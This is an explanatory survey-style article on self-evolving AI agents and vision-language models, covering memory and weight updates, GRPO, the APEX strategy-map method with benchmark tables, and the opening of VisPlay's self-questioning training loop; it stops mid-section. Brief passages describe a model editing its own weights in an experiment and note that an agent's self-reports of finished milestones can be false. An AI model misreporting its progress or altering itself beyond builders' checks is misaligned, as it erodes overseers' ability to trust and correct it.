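# Self-Evolving Agents and Self-Evolving Vision-Language Models

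## What a self-evolving system is and what it can change

A self-evolving system is an AI model or agent that uses tasks, experience or labels it produced itself to change its later behaviour. Most such systems contain a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and writes text in reply. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. An agent is a language model inside a program that gives it instructions and notes and lets it act, for instance by running commands or editing files. A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights once they release it, so an agent that has spent an hour working out the layout of a database starts the next task without that knowledge. Self-evolution is meant to carry such experience forward without a person writing it down or labelling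 it.

The system does this in a loop. It produces something to learn from, either by attempting tasks or by writing new ones. It assesses the result, perhaps by running tests on its code or by comparing several of its own answers. Then it updates some part of itself and starts again. One pass through the loop is called a round, and the model before any self-evolution is called the base model. The agent framework APEX updates a written record of past attempts and leaves the model's weights fixed. In VisPlay, a VLM writes questions about unlabelled images and retrains on its own answers.

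*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into the inputs, the agent system, the environment that returns feedback, and the optimiser that turns feedback into changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates proposing an update from adopting it. The system uses experience to produce a candidate version of the agent, which must pass a check set by the builder. This check gives the builder much of their control over the loop. If the candidate passes, it becomes the agent for the next round. Otherwise, the old version stays in use.

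### Where the boundary lies

In ordinary training, people choose the examples, supply or approve the answers, and decide when to train. A self-evolving system does some of this work itself, often using the same training algorithms. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) therefore defines self-evolution by who directs the learning. It excludes standard distillation, in which a fixed procedure generates training data regardless of what the learner has done so far.

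Self-evolving systems differ in how much work they leave to people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels, from L0 to L4. At L0, a person judges each answer. At L1, a reusable checker applies human criteria, and at L2, the rewards no longer depend on human evaluation. At L3, the system also generates its own tasks or environments. L4 is an idealised loop in which the model, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together. A higher level does not imply that a system is more capable or reliable.

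An agent can retry a task without changing itself. For example, a coding agent may rewrite its patch after a failed test and otherwise stay the same. The surveys disagree about whether some well-known methods count as self-evolution. Gao and colleagues include Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, among their examples of evolving agents. Zhou and colleagues exclude it because only the output improves. The stricter definition seems more useful, since without it nearly every agent that can retry would count as self-evolving. It still allows an agent to evolve during a task. Live-SWE-agent, for instance, writes small utilities for itself while repairing a program and uses them for the rest of the repair. Gao and colleagues call this intra-test-time evolution, and use "inter-test-time" for learning between tasks.

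The criteria of Zhou and colleagues amount to a test with three parts. The system must keep the update as part of itself, later work must actually use it, and that work must go better as a result. A stored note that the agent never retrieves fails on use. So, in effect, does a retrieved note that repeats what the agent would have done anyway. For the last part they compare the agent before and after the update on the same kind of tasks and with the same budget:

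$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[s(A_{t+1}, q; B) - s(A_t, q; B)\right]$$

$A_t$ is the agent before the update, $A_{t+1}$ is the agent after it, $q$ is a task, $B$ is the budget and $s$ is the score. The update has helped if the average difference is above zero. Success on the task that produced the lesson does not count, because a patch can pass its tests even if the debugging rule drawn from it doesn't work on any other task.

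An update can meet the first two conditions and fail badly on the third. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote skills, which are documents in which experts explain how to do a job, with no task, trial run or judgement to guide them. After thirty rounds, agents using the rewritten documents scored 15 points lower on average on the SkillsBench benchmark, and every model did worse on every benchmark. Rewriting made each document more like what the model would have written from the topic alone, and expert knowledge outside that range was lost first. Restoring that knowledge recovered much of the lost performance. The loop had no assessment step, so it could not reject bad rewrites.

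Recursive self-improvement requires more than self-evolution because each gain must also make the system better at producing further gains. A system can satisfy the three-part test without coming near this. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, systems that get better at updating themselves, but no reliable acceleration.

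The idea is much older than language models. In a 1947 lecture, Alan Turing described a machine that alters its own instructions, according to The Rio Times's *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Peter Bentley of University College London says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have refined systems through feedback for decades. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will be useful, which is very hard to do for realistic programs. Self-play got further because a game's rules determine the winner: TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing itself in the early 1990s, and AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go that way in 2017. Language models were later used in Self-Instruct, in which GPT-3 expanded 175 human-written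 tasks into some 52,000 and then trained on them, and in Reflexion, whose agents write a critique of a failed attempt and read it before the next. Both were published in 2023 and used models that are now long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, though their designs are still in use. In Absolute Zero, R-Zero and VisPlay, all from 2025, a model writes the questions it trains on. Zhou and colleagues' collection of 108 methods for coding agents contains two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from an incomplete 2026.

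### What may change

A builder first has to decide which parts of the system the loop may change. Gao and colleagues distinguish the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools and its architecture, and further sort methods by when, how and where the change happens. Fang and colleagues sort methods into techniques for single agents, for groups of agents and for particular fields. Zhou and colleagues use three layers, from shallowest to deepest: assets (including memory and tools), architecture and model parameters. For this decision, it makes sense to group tools with the agent's code, since both are programs.

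| | Memory and instructions | Code and tools | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an update | Very low, but later calls have more text to process | Low to write, often high to evaluate | A training run, in most methods |
| Undoing it | Edit or delete the entry | Restore an earlier version | Restore earlier weights or remove an add-on |
| Reach | Tasks where the entry is in view | Every task that runs the changed code | Potentially every output |
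| Inspection | People can read it | People can read and test it | People can mostly only test behaviour |

Memory is the easiest place to start, because the agent can use a lesson on the next task. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), stores of experience also remained useful when moved between models, in both directions, so an organisation that replaces its model need not lose what the old one had learned. The main limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which old and new entries must share. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) therefore assigns records of particular episodes to an external store, and durable rules that hold in any context to the weights or another learned component.

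Deleting an entry also doesn't remove copies the agent has made elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the places where an agent can store things by persistence, observability, authority, scope and reversibility. It uses the example "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page, this sentence is somebody's claim. Saved as a preference, it affects later work for that user, and as a workflow rule it can affect many later tasks. Deleting the preference leaves the rule in force. Reversal is therefore as easy as the table suggests only if the builder tracks what the system has derived from each entry.

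A self-evolving system can save a lesson as a tool or code that it can run. *Metis* (2026) keeps text notes, which commit the agent to little, and turns a plan into a callable tool only when the plan recurs and passes validation. This order is sensible because a wrong note is easier to ignore than a wrong function. Changes to the harness, the program that controls what the model sees and when it acts, have broader effects. Zhou and colleagues give the example of moving a validation step ahead of a resource-intensive rewrite. This gives the agent no new ability, but it changes which assumptions remain in the finished work. The Darwin Gödel Machine even edits its own codebase.

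Such edits are readable, but most methods require a full evaluation to determine whether one helped, which can take a lot of compute. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) extends HyperAgents with a component that predicts how a proposed change will affect each task, so that the system can revise the change before testing it. The extended system's average performance over successive generations was up to 46% higher than that of HyperAgents, and gains persisted when both had the same token budget.

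Changing the weights can affect more of a system's behavior than changing any other part. A lesson stored in the weights takes up no context and needs no retrieval. However, an update that helps one task can damage others, and it is hard to undo because nobody can locate a particular lesson in the weights. Builders can make updates easier to reverse by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. Removing the adapter restores the base model, but it also discards everything else the adapter learned.

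Working out what a model does from its weights may become easier. GPT-6 Astra determined from the weights alone that a small network had been trained to play the video game Pong, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. The models it examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra, so behavioural tests remain the main check for large models.

Some models can now also edit their own weights without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights, graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could test an edit up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw it. The Rio Times reports that eight sessions under the main protocol ended in three submissions and five withdrawals.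 The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on one from an earlier session.

People who build coding agents have mostly avoided changing the model's weights. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues collected, 51 mainly change assets, 43 the architecture and 14 the weights. Only six of the 75 methods from 2026 mainly change the weights. These figures count papers and don't measure which approach works best.

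### How a reward changes the weights

Most systems that update their weights use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy so that behaviour that earns a high reward becomes more likely. The policy is the rule that decides what to do or say next, here a language model together with its instructions and memory. The reward is a number that scores what the policy did. When answers are checkable, a program can assign the reward by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. People don't have to read each response, but they do have to supply the solutions or tests.

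A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy question it is what one would expect, and on a hard one it is news. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, therefore commonly trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and this network can be as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. As Yang and colleagues set it out, the policy answers the same question $G$ times, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the group itself supplies the standard of comparison:

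$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy gives four answers and two are right, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then makes the words of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less so. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises it for straying from a reference model. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G - 1$ in place of $G$ arrives at about ±0.87, which alters the size of the step and not its direction.)

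If only one of the four answers is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a right answer affects the policy more when right answers are rare. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question.

The formula works with any source of rewards. A system that writes its own questions often has no answer key, so a pseudo-label can take the place of a human label. A pseudo-label is an answer that the system produced and that training treats as correct, although it may be wrong.

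A common way to get a pseudo-label is by majority vote. The policy answers the same question several times, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. If five of eight answers are 12, every answer of 12 earns the reward, even if the correct answer is 14.

### Memory and weights on the same tasks

A system can update both its memory and its weights. *ENGRAM* (2026) lists several methods that do this, and examines when stored experience should enter training and when the written record can then be removed. It is hard to tell how much each kind of update contributes by comparing separate papers, because they use different tasks and models.

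*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares memory with weight updates, using one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a file system with its apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent met the tasks of each environment one after another, in five different orders. Its score counted only the 16 attempts it made at each new task before learning from that task. The memory method replayed past attempts in the context, without summaries. The weight updates trained an adapter using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. In both cases, the benchmark's own grader judged each attempt, so neither method relied on pseudo-labels.

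| What the agent could change | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, by GRPO | 37.0% |
| Memory, best variant | 49.4% |
| Memory and weights, best variant | 51.6% |

The best memory variant kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding new ones when it reached its text limit. Adding GRPO to this variant improved results by 2.2 points, a small gain given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. GRPO helped more, by 6.3 points, when the memory also included failed attempts. Updating the weights does not always help. Another method trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen extra information, and when used alone it left the agent slightly below the baseline.

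The streams were short, between 21 and 44 tasks, which probably favours memory because it works from the first entry. On the database, the longest stream, GRPO alone scored slightly higher than the best memory variant, 33.1% to 32.7%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one longer stream in a different environment, but the gap in the table may not hold over thousands of tasks.

Records of the agents' actions show that with memory, they looked up far less about their surroundings and finished sooner. They also became less careful, and on the database they more often submitted a query without first running one. Adding GRPO restored some of the checking while keeping lookups low. On a task that involved splitting an electricity bill among roommates, the agent with memory alone passed 10 of 16 attempts and inspected the final state in 6% of them. With GRPO added, it passed all 16 and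 inspected the final state in 44%.

For a builder with a few dozen related tasks and a reliable grader, this favours starting with memory, also the easiest of the three to read and undo. Weight updates become worthwhile when the agent already has the information it needs about its environment but still fails through bad habits, such as not checking its work.

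## Improving an agent through a record of what it has tried

An agent that reads notes on its past attempts tends to repeat what worked, even when a better option exists. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a 5-by-5 maze of rooms, some of which hold bonus points. In each attempt, or episode, the agent has ten steps and sees only a description of its current room and the exits. One agent used Reflexion, so it read its own critiques of earlier attempts. Over 20 episodes, it settled on a route to a 40-point room and never found the 80-point room. An agent with no memory, running on the same model (Gemini 3 Flash), wandered more and scored less on average, but it sometimes reached the 80-point room.

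Li and colleagues call this exploration collapse, in which the agent settles into a familiar routine and no longer finds better ones. They saw it in most of their comparisons on three text adventure games. The average score stays high while the agent's behaviour narrows, so the collapse is easy to miss. Reinforcement learning on the weights can narrow a model's behaviour in a similar way. The memoryless agent's occasional score of 80 proves that the model could find the room. That agent was not the better player, though, because comparing the highest of 20 scores favours any agent whose results vary widely.

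Removing the agent's memory would not solve the problem. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) describes how agents with poor memory also return to behaviours they have already exhausted. It trains the memory and the agent together, with rewards for reaching something new, whereas APEX changes only what the agent writes down.

### What other methods store

*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) usually keeps only one to three critiques so that they fit in the context. Each critique explains a mistake and proposes a correction. These critiques help an agent fix its current approach, but they don't list the alternatives it could have tried but didn't.

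*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a playbook of separate entries, each with counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. One model call draws lessons from an attempt, another turns them into new entries, and ordinary code merges these into the playbook. The edits are small because a model that rewrites a whole memory may discard most of it. In one run of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, a single rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 122. The agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no memory.

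*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies as items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body. A language model judges whether an attempt succeeded, and the system draws items from failures as well as successes. Before a new task, the agent retrieves the items most similar to it.

*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes more of the agent at once. After each episode, a second model rewrites the agent's instructions, records which actions raised the score and which led nowhere, and adjusts settings such as how random the agent's choices are. This produces several new versions of the agent. The system then plays the version with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is its average score plus a bonus that is larger the less often it has played. The previous version stays in the pool, so one lucky score can't commit the system to a bad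 change. Most of the benefit came from rewriting the instructions. On the game Detective, EvoTest collected 94% of the available points over a session, compared with 82% without the record of actions and 52% without the rewriting.

JitRL, short for Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning, uses its memory to change the model's choices directly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, store each past step as a situation, an action and the total reward that followed, with later rewards counting for less. When the agent meets a similar situation, the method estimates each action's advantage $\hat{A}$, which is the average return after that action minus the average return over all the similar cases. It adds this to the logit $z$, the score that the model gives the action before turning scores into probabilities:

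$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta \, \hat{A}(s,a)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly experience affects the model's scores. In one example, an agent had to find customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. The model initially scored the "Catalog" link 0.90 and the "Marketing" link 0.70. Past attempts had found the reviews under "Marketing", and the update changed the scores to 0.40 for "Catalog" and 1.40 for "Marketing". Updating the scores gave 52.3% success on this site, compared with 48.4% when the same retrieved experience was put into the prompt instead.

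JitRL also explores by giving some untried actions a bonus, but only one step at a time, among the candidate actions for the current situation. None of these methods keeps a list of larger goals that the agent has noticed but never pursued.

### The strategy map and the choice of what to do next

APEX keeps such a list as a map. Each point on the map is a milestone, which is a sub-goal written in plain language with the actions that lead to it. For example, the sub-goal "collect the brass lantern" is stored with the actions of going north and taking the lantern. An arrow from one milestone to another means that the agent must achieve the first before it can attempt the second. The arrows never form a loop, so the map is a directed acyclic graph. For each milestone $v$, APEX also stores the number of visits $n(v)$, the average reward $\bar{r}(v)$ and the variance of the rewards.

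Suppose an invented game has three milestones. The agent earns 6 points for searching a garden, none for taking a key, and 20 for unlocking a treasure room with that key. The map's only arrow between milestones goes from the key to the treasure room.

During an episode, APEX tracks the set $s$ of milestones that the agent has achieved so far. The eligible milestones are those outside $s$ whose prerequisites are all inside it:

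$$\mathcal{A}(s) = \{\, v \notin s : \text{every prerequisite of } v \text{ is in } s \,\}$$

At the start of the invented game, the garden and the key are eligible. The treasure room becomes eligible only once the agent has the key, so an agent that fails to get the key spends no steps on a locked door.

APEX chooses among the eligible milestones by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options whose value is uncertain. It draws a random score for each milestone from a bell curve centred on the average reward, and pursues the milestone with the highest draw:

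$$\text{score}(v) \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\bar{r}(v),\ \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(v)/n(v)}\right)$$

The second term is the width of the curve, which is the standard error of the average. It is larger when the rewards have varied more, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. Suppose the agent has tried the garden and the key four times each. The garden earned 6 every time. The key was credited with 10 in two episodes and 0 in the other two, using a calculation explained below. The key's average is 5 and its variance is 25, so its width is $\sqrt{25/4} = 2.5$. The garden's variance is zero, but APEX sets a minimum width of 1, so the garden's width is 1.

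An agent that took the option with the higher average would choose the garden every time. With Thompson sampling, the key's draw is higher than the garden's about 36% of the time, so the agent keeps testing whether the key is worth more than its current average. After one visit to a milestone, APEX sets the width to 100, so the next draw is almost pure chance. A milestone with no visits gets an infinite score, so the agent always chooses it first.

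The agent can still pursue the key after searching the garden, but an episode lasts only 120 steps, so which branches it reaches depends on the order in which it tries them. APEX chooses again whenever the agent achieves a milestone or gives up on one. The agent gives up on a new milestone after 40 steps and a familiar one after 20. The agent itself reports whether it has achieved a milestone, so a false report makes later milestones eligible too early.

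### How the map changes

Every five episodes, APEX updates the map from a language model's summaries of those episodes. The update begins with Map Refinement, in which the model may record only what happened. It corrects the actions listed for a milestone, removes duplicates and fixes wrong arrows. If the map had an arrow from the key to the garden, and the agent then searched the garden without the key, the model would delete that arrow.

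Return Propagation then updates the averages. A language model first divides the points scored in an episode among the milestones that the agent attempted. On this count alone the key would always be worth nothing, and the agent would learn to ignore it. APEX therefore passes part of each reward back along the arrows:

$$G_v = r(v) + \gamma\,(G_{u_1} + \dots + G_{u_k})$$

Here $r(v)$ is the milestone's own reward, and $u_1$ to $u_k$ are the milestones that $v$ directly enables and that the agent attempted in the same episode. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much credit flows back. APEX uses 0.6, but 0.5 makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose the agent searches the garden, takes the key and then opens the treasure room:

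- The treasure room enables nothing further, so its credit is 20.
- The key's credit is 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.
- The garden enables nothing, so its credit is 6.

If the agent takes the key but never gets into the room, the key's credit for that episode is 0. This is how the key got two 10s and two 0s in the example above.

A simpler rule would pass credit back through the order of play, giving each milestone a share of the credit for whatever came next. The garden would then receive 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11, more than the key, although searching it did nothing to open the room. Following the arrows avoids this mistake but can still count a reward twice. If a lamp is needed for both a key and a map, and the treasure requires both, the lamp receives credit along two routes. With APEX's discount, it would receive 0.72 of the treasure's value, while the key and the map, which are closer to the treasure,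 would get 0.6 each.

Neither of these updates adds anything the agent has not yet attempted. Fork Discovery does this by having a language model read the map and the summaries and look for things the agent saw or could have done but never tried. If a summary mentions a trapdoor in the treasure room, for example, the model can add "open the trapdoor" as a new milestone, with the treasure room as its prerequisite. Because the new milestone has no visits, the agent will try it the next time it reaches the room. The model may add at most six milestones per update, and Fork Discovery stops at episode 30 so that the agent can spend the remaining episodes using what it has found.

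APEX also keeps up to 20 general lessons in the prompt, for example about actions that lose points, and asks a language model to diagnose milestones that the agent has tried at least three times without reward. Li and colleagues do not test the system without these two aids, so how much the aids contribute to the gains is unknown.

### Results on games and websites

Li and colleagues tested APEX on nine text adventure games from the Jericho collection. The agent types commands, reads the game's output and receives points for progress. With each method, the agent started from the same model and played each game for 50 episodes. The result is the average score over the last five episodes.

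| Game | No memory | Best other method | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 39.8 | 59.8 (Reflexion) | 73.0 |
| Balances | 11.0 | 20.0 (Reflexion) | 23.0 |
| Zork3 | 2.8 | 3.0 (Reflexion) | 4.6 |
| Temple | 6.2 | 10.0 (EvoTest) | 20.8 |
| Pentari | 6.0 | 19.0 (ACE) | 46.0 |
| Ludicorp | 13.6 | 48.0 (EvoTest) | 58.8 |
| Deephome | 17.2 | 56.8 (EvoTest) | 103.4 |
| Detective | 70.0 | 314.0 (EvoTest) | 322.0 |
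| Ztuu | 0.0 | 25.0 (EvoTest) | 29.0 |

APEX scored highest in every game. It more than doubled the next best score on Temple and Pentari, but beat it by less than 3% on Detective. Memory did not always help the other methods. On Deephome, ACE scored 8.4, about half the agent's score without memory.

Some gains follow directly from a new milestone. In Pentari, the agent had come across a chest but never deliberately opened it. After Fork Discovery added "Open Chest" to the map, the average score rose from 28 to 43. In Deephome, Fork Discovery added "Restore City Power", which requires the agent to first dispel a phantom and obtain a pickaxe, and scores rose from 33 to 71. Reflexion's scores on that game stayed between 30 and 40.

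The second test used WebArena, where an agent completes tasks such as editing a page or finding an order on working copies of websites. Each method attempted all 812 tasks five times and was scored on its success rate over the last three attempts. APEX reached 55.9% overall. The Memory baseline came second with 50.5%, ahead of EvoTest, ACE and Reflexion. It simply puts transcripts of past attempts into the context and drops the oldest when space runs out. APEX's largest lead was on the Reddit-style forum, with 68.2% against 53.8%.

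APEX cost about as much to run as the other methods. Its model fees for the WebArena test were $318, compared with $278 for the agent without memory and $306 to $324 for the other four. Training weights costs much more. Li and colleagues estimate about $9,900 for WebRL, which trains a web agent by reinforcement learning, compared with $290 for JitRL.

To find out which parts of APEX matter, Li and colleagues changed one at a time on three games:

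| Version of APEX | Zork1 | Pentari | Ztuu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Plain list of milestones, no prerequisites | 52.1 | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| No Fork Discovery | 65.0 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| UCB instead of Thompson sampling | 59.7 | 43.0 | 12.0 |
| Highest average, with an occasional random choice | 48.0 | 35.0 | 1.0 |
| Credit follows the order of play | 71.6 | 35.0 | 17.0 |

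Every change lowered every score. Fork Discovery made little difference on Zork1 but a very large one on Ztuu, where the agent has to try directions it has previously ignored. The map is also of little use without a good way of choosing from it. With the occasional random choice, APEX scored 1.0 on Ztuu, below Reflexion's 5.0. Updating the map after every episode lowered the Zork1 score to 34.6, below that of the agent with no memory, probably because one episode is too little evidence for redrawing the map.

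### How firm the gains are

Li and colleagues do not report repeating any of the Jericho runs. They print a margin of error beside each score, such as 73.0 ± 13.7 for Zork1, but these margins are consistent with the spread of the last five episodes within one run, so they indicate how steadily the agent played at the end. They do not measure how much the score would change if APEX started again with an empty map. That variation could be large, because a single discovery can double the score for the rest of the run. The last five episodes all benefit from the same discoveries, so they are not independent tests of the method.

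The main results give APEX a Zork1 score of 73.0 with the default of five episodes between updates, but the comparison of update intervals reports 70.2 for five episodes and 73.0 for two. APEX beats the other methods with either score.

The order of the other methods is less stable. On Zork1 with Gemini 3 Flash, APEX reports a score of 59.8 for Reflexion and 42.0 for EvoTest. JitRL, which has the same first author, reports the reverse order with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, with EvoTest at 54 and Reflexion at 35 in the final episode. EvoTest also beat Reflexion when Li and colleagues repeated the APEX comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Reflexion's 59.8 may therefore be a lucky run, or Reflexion may work unusually well with Gemini 3 Flash. A single run per model is not enough to tell which.

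The APEX comparison omits JitRL, which scored 69 on Zork1 with the weaker model. That score comes from one episode, while APEX's 73.0 is an average of five, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, JitRL may come closer to APEX than any baseline in the table.

APEX came first in all nine games, which is unlikely to be luck alone, and it also led on all three games tested with each of the two other models. This is good evidence that APEX helps on these games, though the evidence for the exact size of any one gain is weak.

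### Repeated tasks and new ones

The main tests let every method replay the same task and learn from its score. He et al. introduced this protocol for Jericho, where every episode of a game starts from the same position. The protocol fairly tests learning by practice, but many real tasks occur only once, and often nobody scores the result.

Replaying also makes simple strategies strong. An agent with no other memory could save the transcript of its best episode and repeat it. In the maze, this would have secured the 80 as soon as the agent found it by chance, without any map. The APEX tests don't include such an agent. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that future studies should compare self-evolving agents with plain retries that have a similar budget and the same feedback, because repeated attempts raise the chance of success even if the agent learns nothing between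 them.

In one test, on WebArena, Li and colleagues ruled out practice on the task itself by giving each method experience only from other tasks.

| Site | No memory | Memory (transcripts) | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 33.9% | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Reddit | 44.5% | 52.7% | 56.6% |
| GitLab | 35.9% | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| CMS (site administration) | 43.9% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Map | 49.2% | 55.1% | 56.0% |

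APEX still beats the agent without memory on every site, so some of what it learns does carry over. But plain transcripts provide most of that benefit with less effort. Averaged over the five sites, APEX scores 11.1 points above the agent without memory, and the transcripts score 8.8 points above it. APEX's average lead over the transcripts is 2.3 points here, compared with 5.8 on repeated tasks, and on the site administration tasks the transcripts do slightly better. On the Reddit-style forum, where APEX had its largest lead, that lead shrinks from 14.4 points to 3.9.

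Differences of one or two points may be noise. The agent without memory starts every episode from scratch, so its results should be about the same in both tests. They differ by at most 1.2 points on four sites, but on Map the agent scored 56.3% in one test and 49.2% in the other, a difference several times as large as APEX's lead there. The strategy map therefore mainly helps the agent get better at a task it will meet again.

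ReasoningBank was designed from the start for new tasks without an answer key. The agent received the WebArena tasks in a stream and had only its own judgement of whether it had succeeded. Ouyang and colleagues report gains of 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points over no memory with three models. Song and colleagues later tested it with four other models, over three complete runs, and found gains of only 0.2 to 1.5 points, even though they gave ReasoningBank the official outcomes and reference answers while it built its memory. The models and set-ups differ, so the later result does not refute the earlier one, but it is a reason to expect smaller gains on a new model.

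Song and colleagues' own method, Hippo, added 7.4 to 8.7 points in the same test. It attempts each task several times, compares the attempts to find the decision that made the difference, and merges the resulting lesson with existing ones, stating when each applies. The gain was 8.7 points with both the strongest of the four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, so better models do not seem to make memory unnecessary. Hippo's result also needs independent confirmation, because the authors' own method comes out best overall in each of these papers, and methods often look weaker when other people run them.

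Whether an agent can learn from new tasks also depends on the feedback it gets. ACE raised the score on a financial tagging task from 70.7% to 76.7% when it could learn from the correct answers as it went along. Without those answers, the score fell to 67.3%, which was worse than having no playbook. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misleading lessons that enter the context when there is no reliable feedback to expose them. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate everyday apps, ACE did well without the answers because the agent could see whether its code ran.

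### What happens as the record grows

A record that only grows eventually causes problems. Song and colleagues tested a version that saved lessons from every attempt and never merged or removed any. Its performance improved at first, then declined, and ended below that of the agent with no memory. It kept retrieving flawed lessons, and duplicates and contradictions made the right one harder to find. A growing memory can also make an agent less safe.

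Builders do not yet have a reliable early warning that an agent's memory is about to fail. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, examined 805 saved memories from 13 methods, including ACE and ReasoningBank. The average similarity between entries gave no advance warning of falling accuracy, although a common theory holds that memories fail because their entries become too similar. More detailed measures did not consistently improve on simply counting the entries. When they applied warning systems trained on this collection to new runs, more than half of the verdicts on stable memories were false alarms.

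Those new runs lasted up to 5,000 tasks, and the memories with a size limit showed no sudden collapse. The memory that failed put every entry it had ever saved into the prompt. Its success rate had been only 4% to 8%, and it dropped to zero once the memory exceeded the model's 272,000-token limit. Each run used only one order of tasks, so a slow decline in the limited memories remains possible. For now, it is sensible to cap the record, track its length in tokens and regularly test the agent on tasks it doesn't learn from.

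APEX partly follows this advice. It limits the number of lessons, stops looking for new milestones after episode 30, and shows the agent guidance for the current milestone instead of its whole history. But nobody has tested it over thousands of tasks. On WebArena, it also starts a new map whenever a task looks unlike the earlier ones, so the number of maps can keep growing.

Its main limit is that Fork Discovery draws milestones only from past episodes, so the map cannot include a strategy that left no trace in them. If no summary mentions the trapdoor, the agent will never have "open the trapdoor" as a goal. Li and colleagues add that the language model may miss subtle clues, and that the method suits tasks that divide naturally into milestones. A task with gradual progress, such as making a program faster, would need a different way to record what the agent has tried.

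## Training a vision-language model on questions it writes itself

Unlike APEX, *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues) doesn't need a person to set the task or score the result. Its vision-language model writes questions about unlabelled images, answers each one several times, and retrains on the answers it gives most often. The method appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2026. It extends the text-only design of *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) to images, and has become the standard procedure that later systems modify.

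### Two roles and 47,000 images

VisPlay starts from two copies of one base model. One copy, the questioner, writes the tasks. Other papers call this role the challenger or proposer. The other copy, the solver, answers them. VisPlay calls it the reasoner. The copies become different as training changes each one. VisPlay uses three base models in its experiments: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion weights, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion, and MiMo-VL with 7 billion.

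The training images come from Vision-47K, a collection of about 47,000 pictures from the web. According to the supplement to *VisPlay*, roughly 12,000 come from exams and textbooks, 10,000 are charts, 8,000 are medical images and 7,000 are driving scenes. The other 10,000 are a mixture. The collection includes questions and answers, but VisPlay uses only the images.

People still shape the loop in other ways. Many of the images are teaching material that somebody drew so that students could answer questions about it, and He and colleagues wrote the instructions for both roles. The questioner must write exactly one question per attempt, and the question must require analysis, not just description. It has to be a yes/no question, a choice between four options, or a question with a numerical answer. The solver must reason step by step and put its final answer in a marked box, so that a program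 can find it and compare it with other answers.

### What happens in a round

Each round trains the questioner first, while the solver's weights stay fixed. The questioner writes eight questions for each image. The solver then answers each question $m$ times, with some randomness so that its answers can differ. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, even if it gets well under half the votes.

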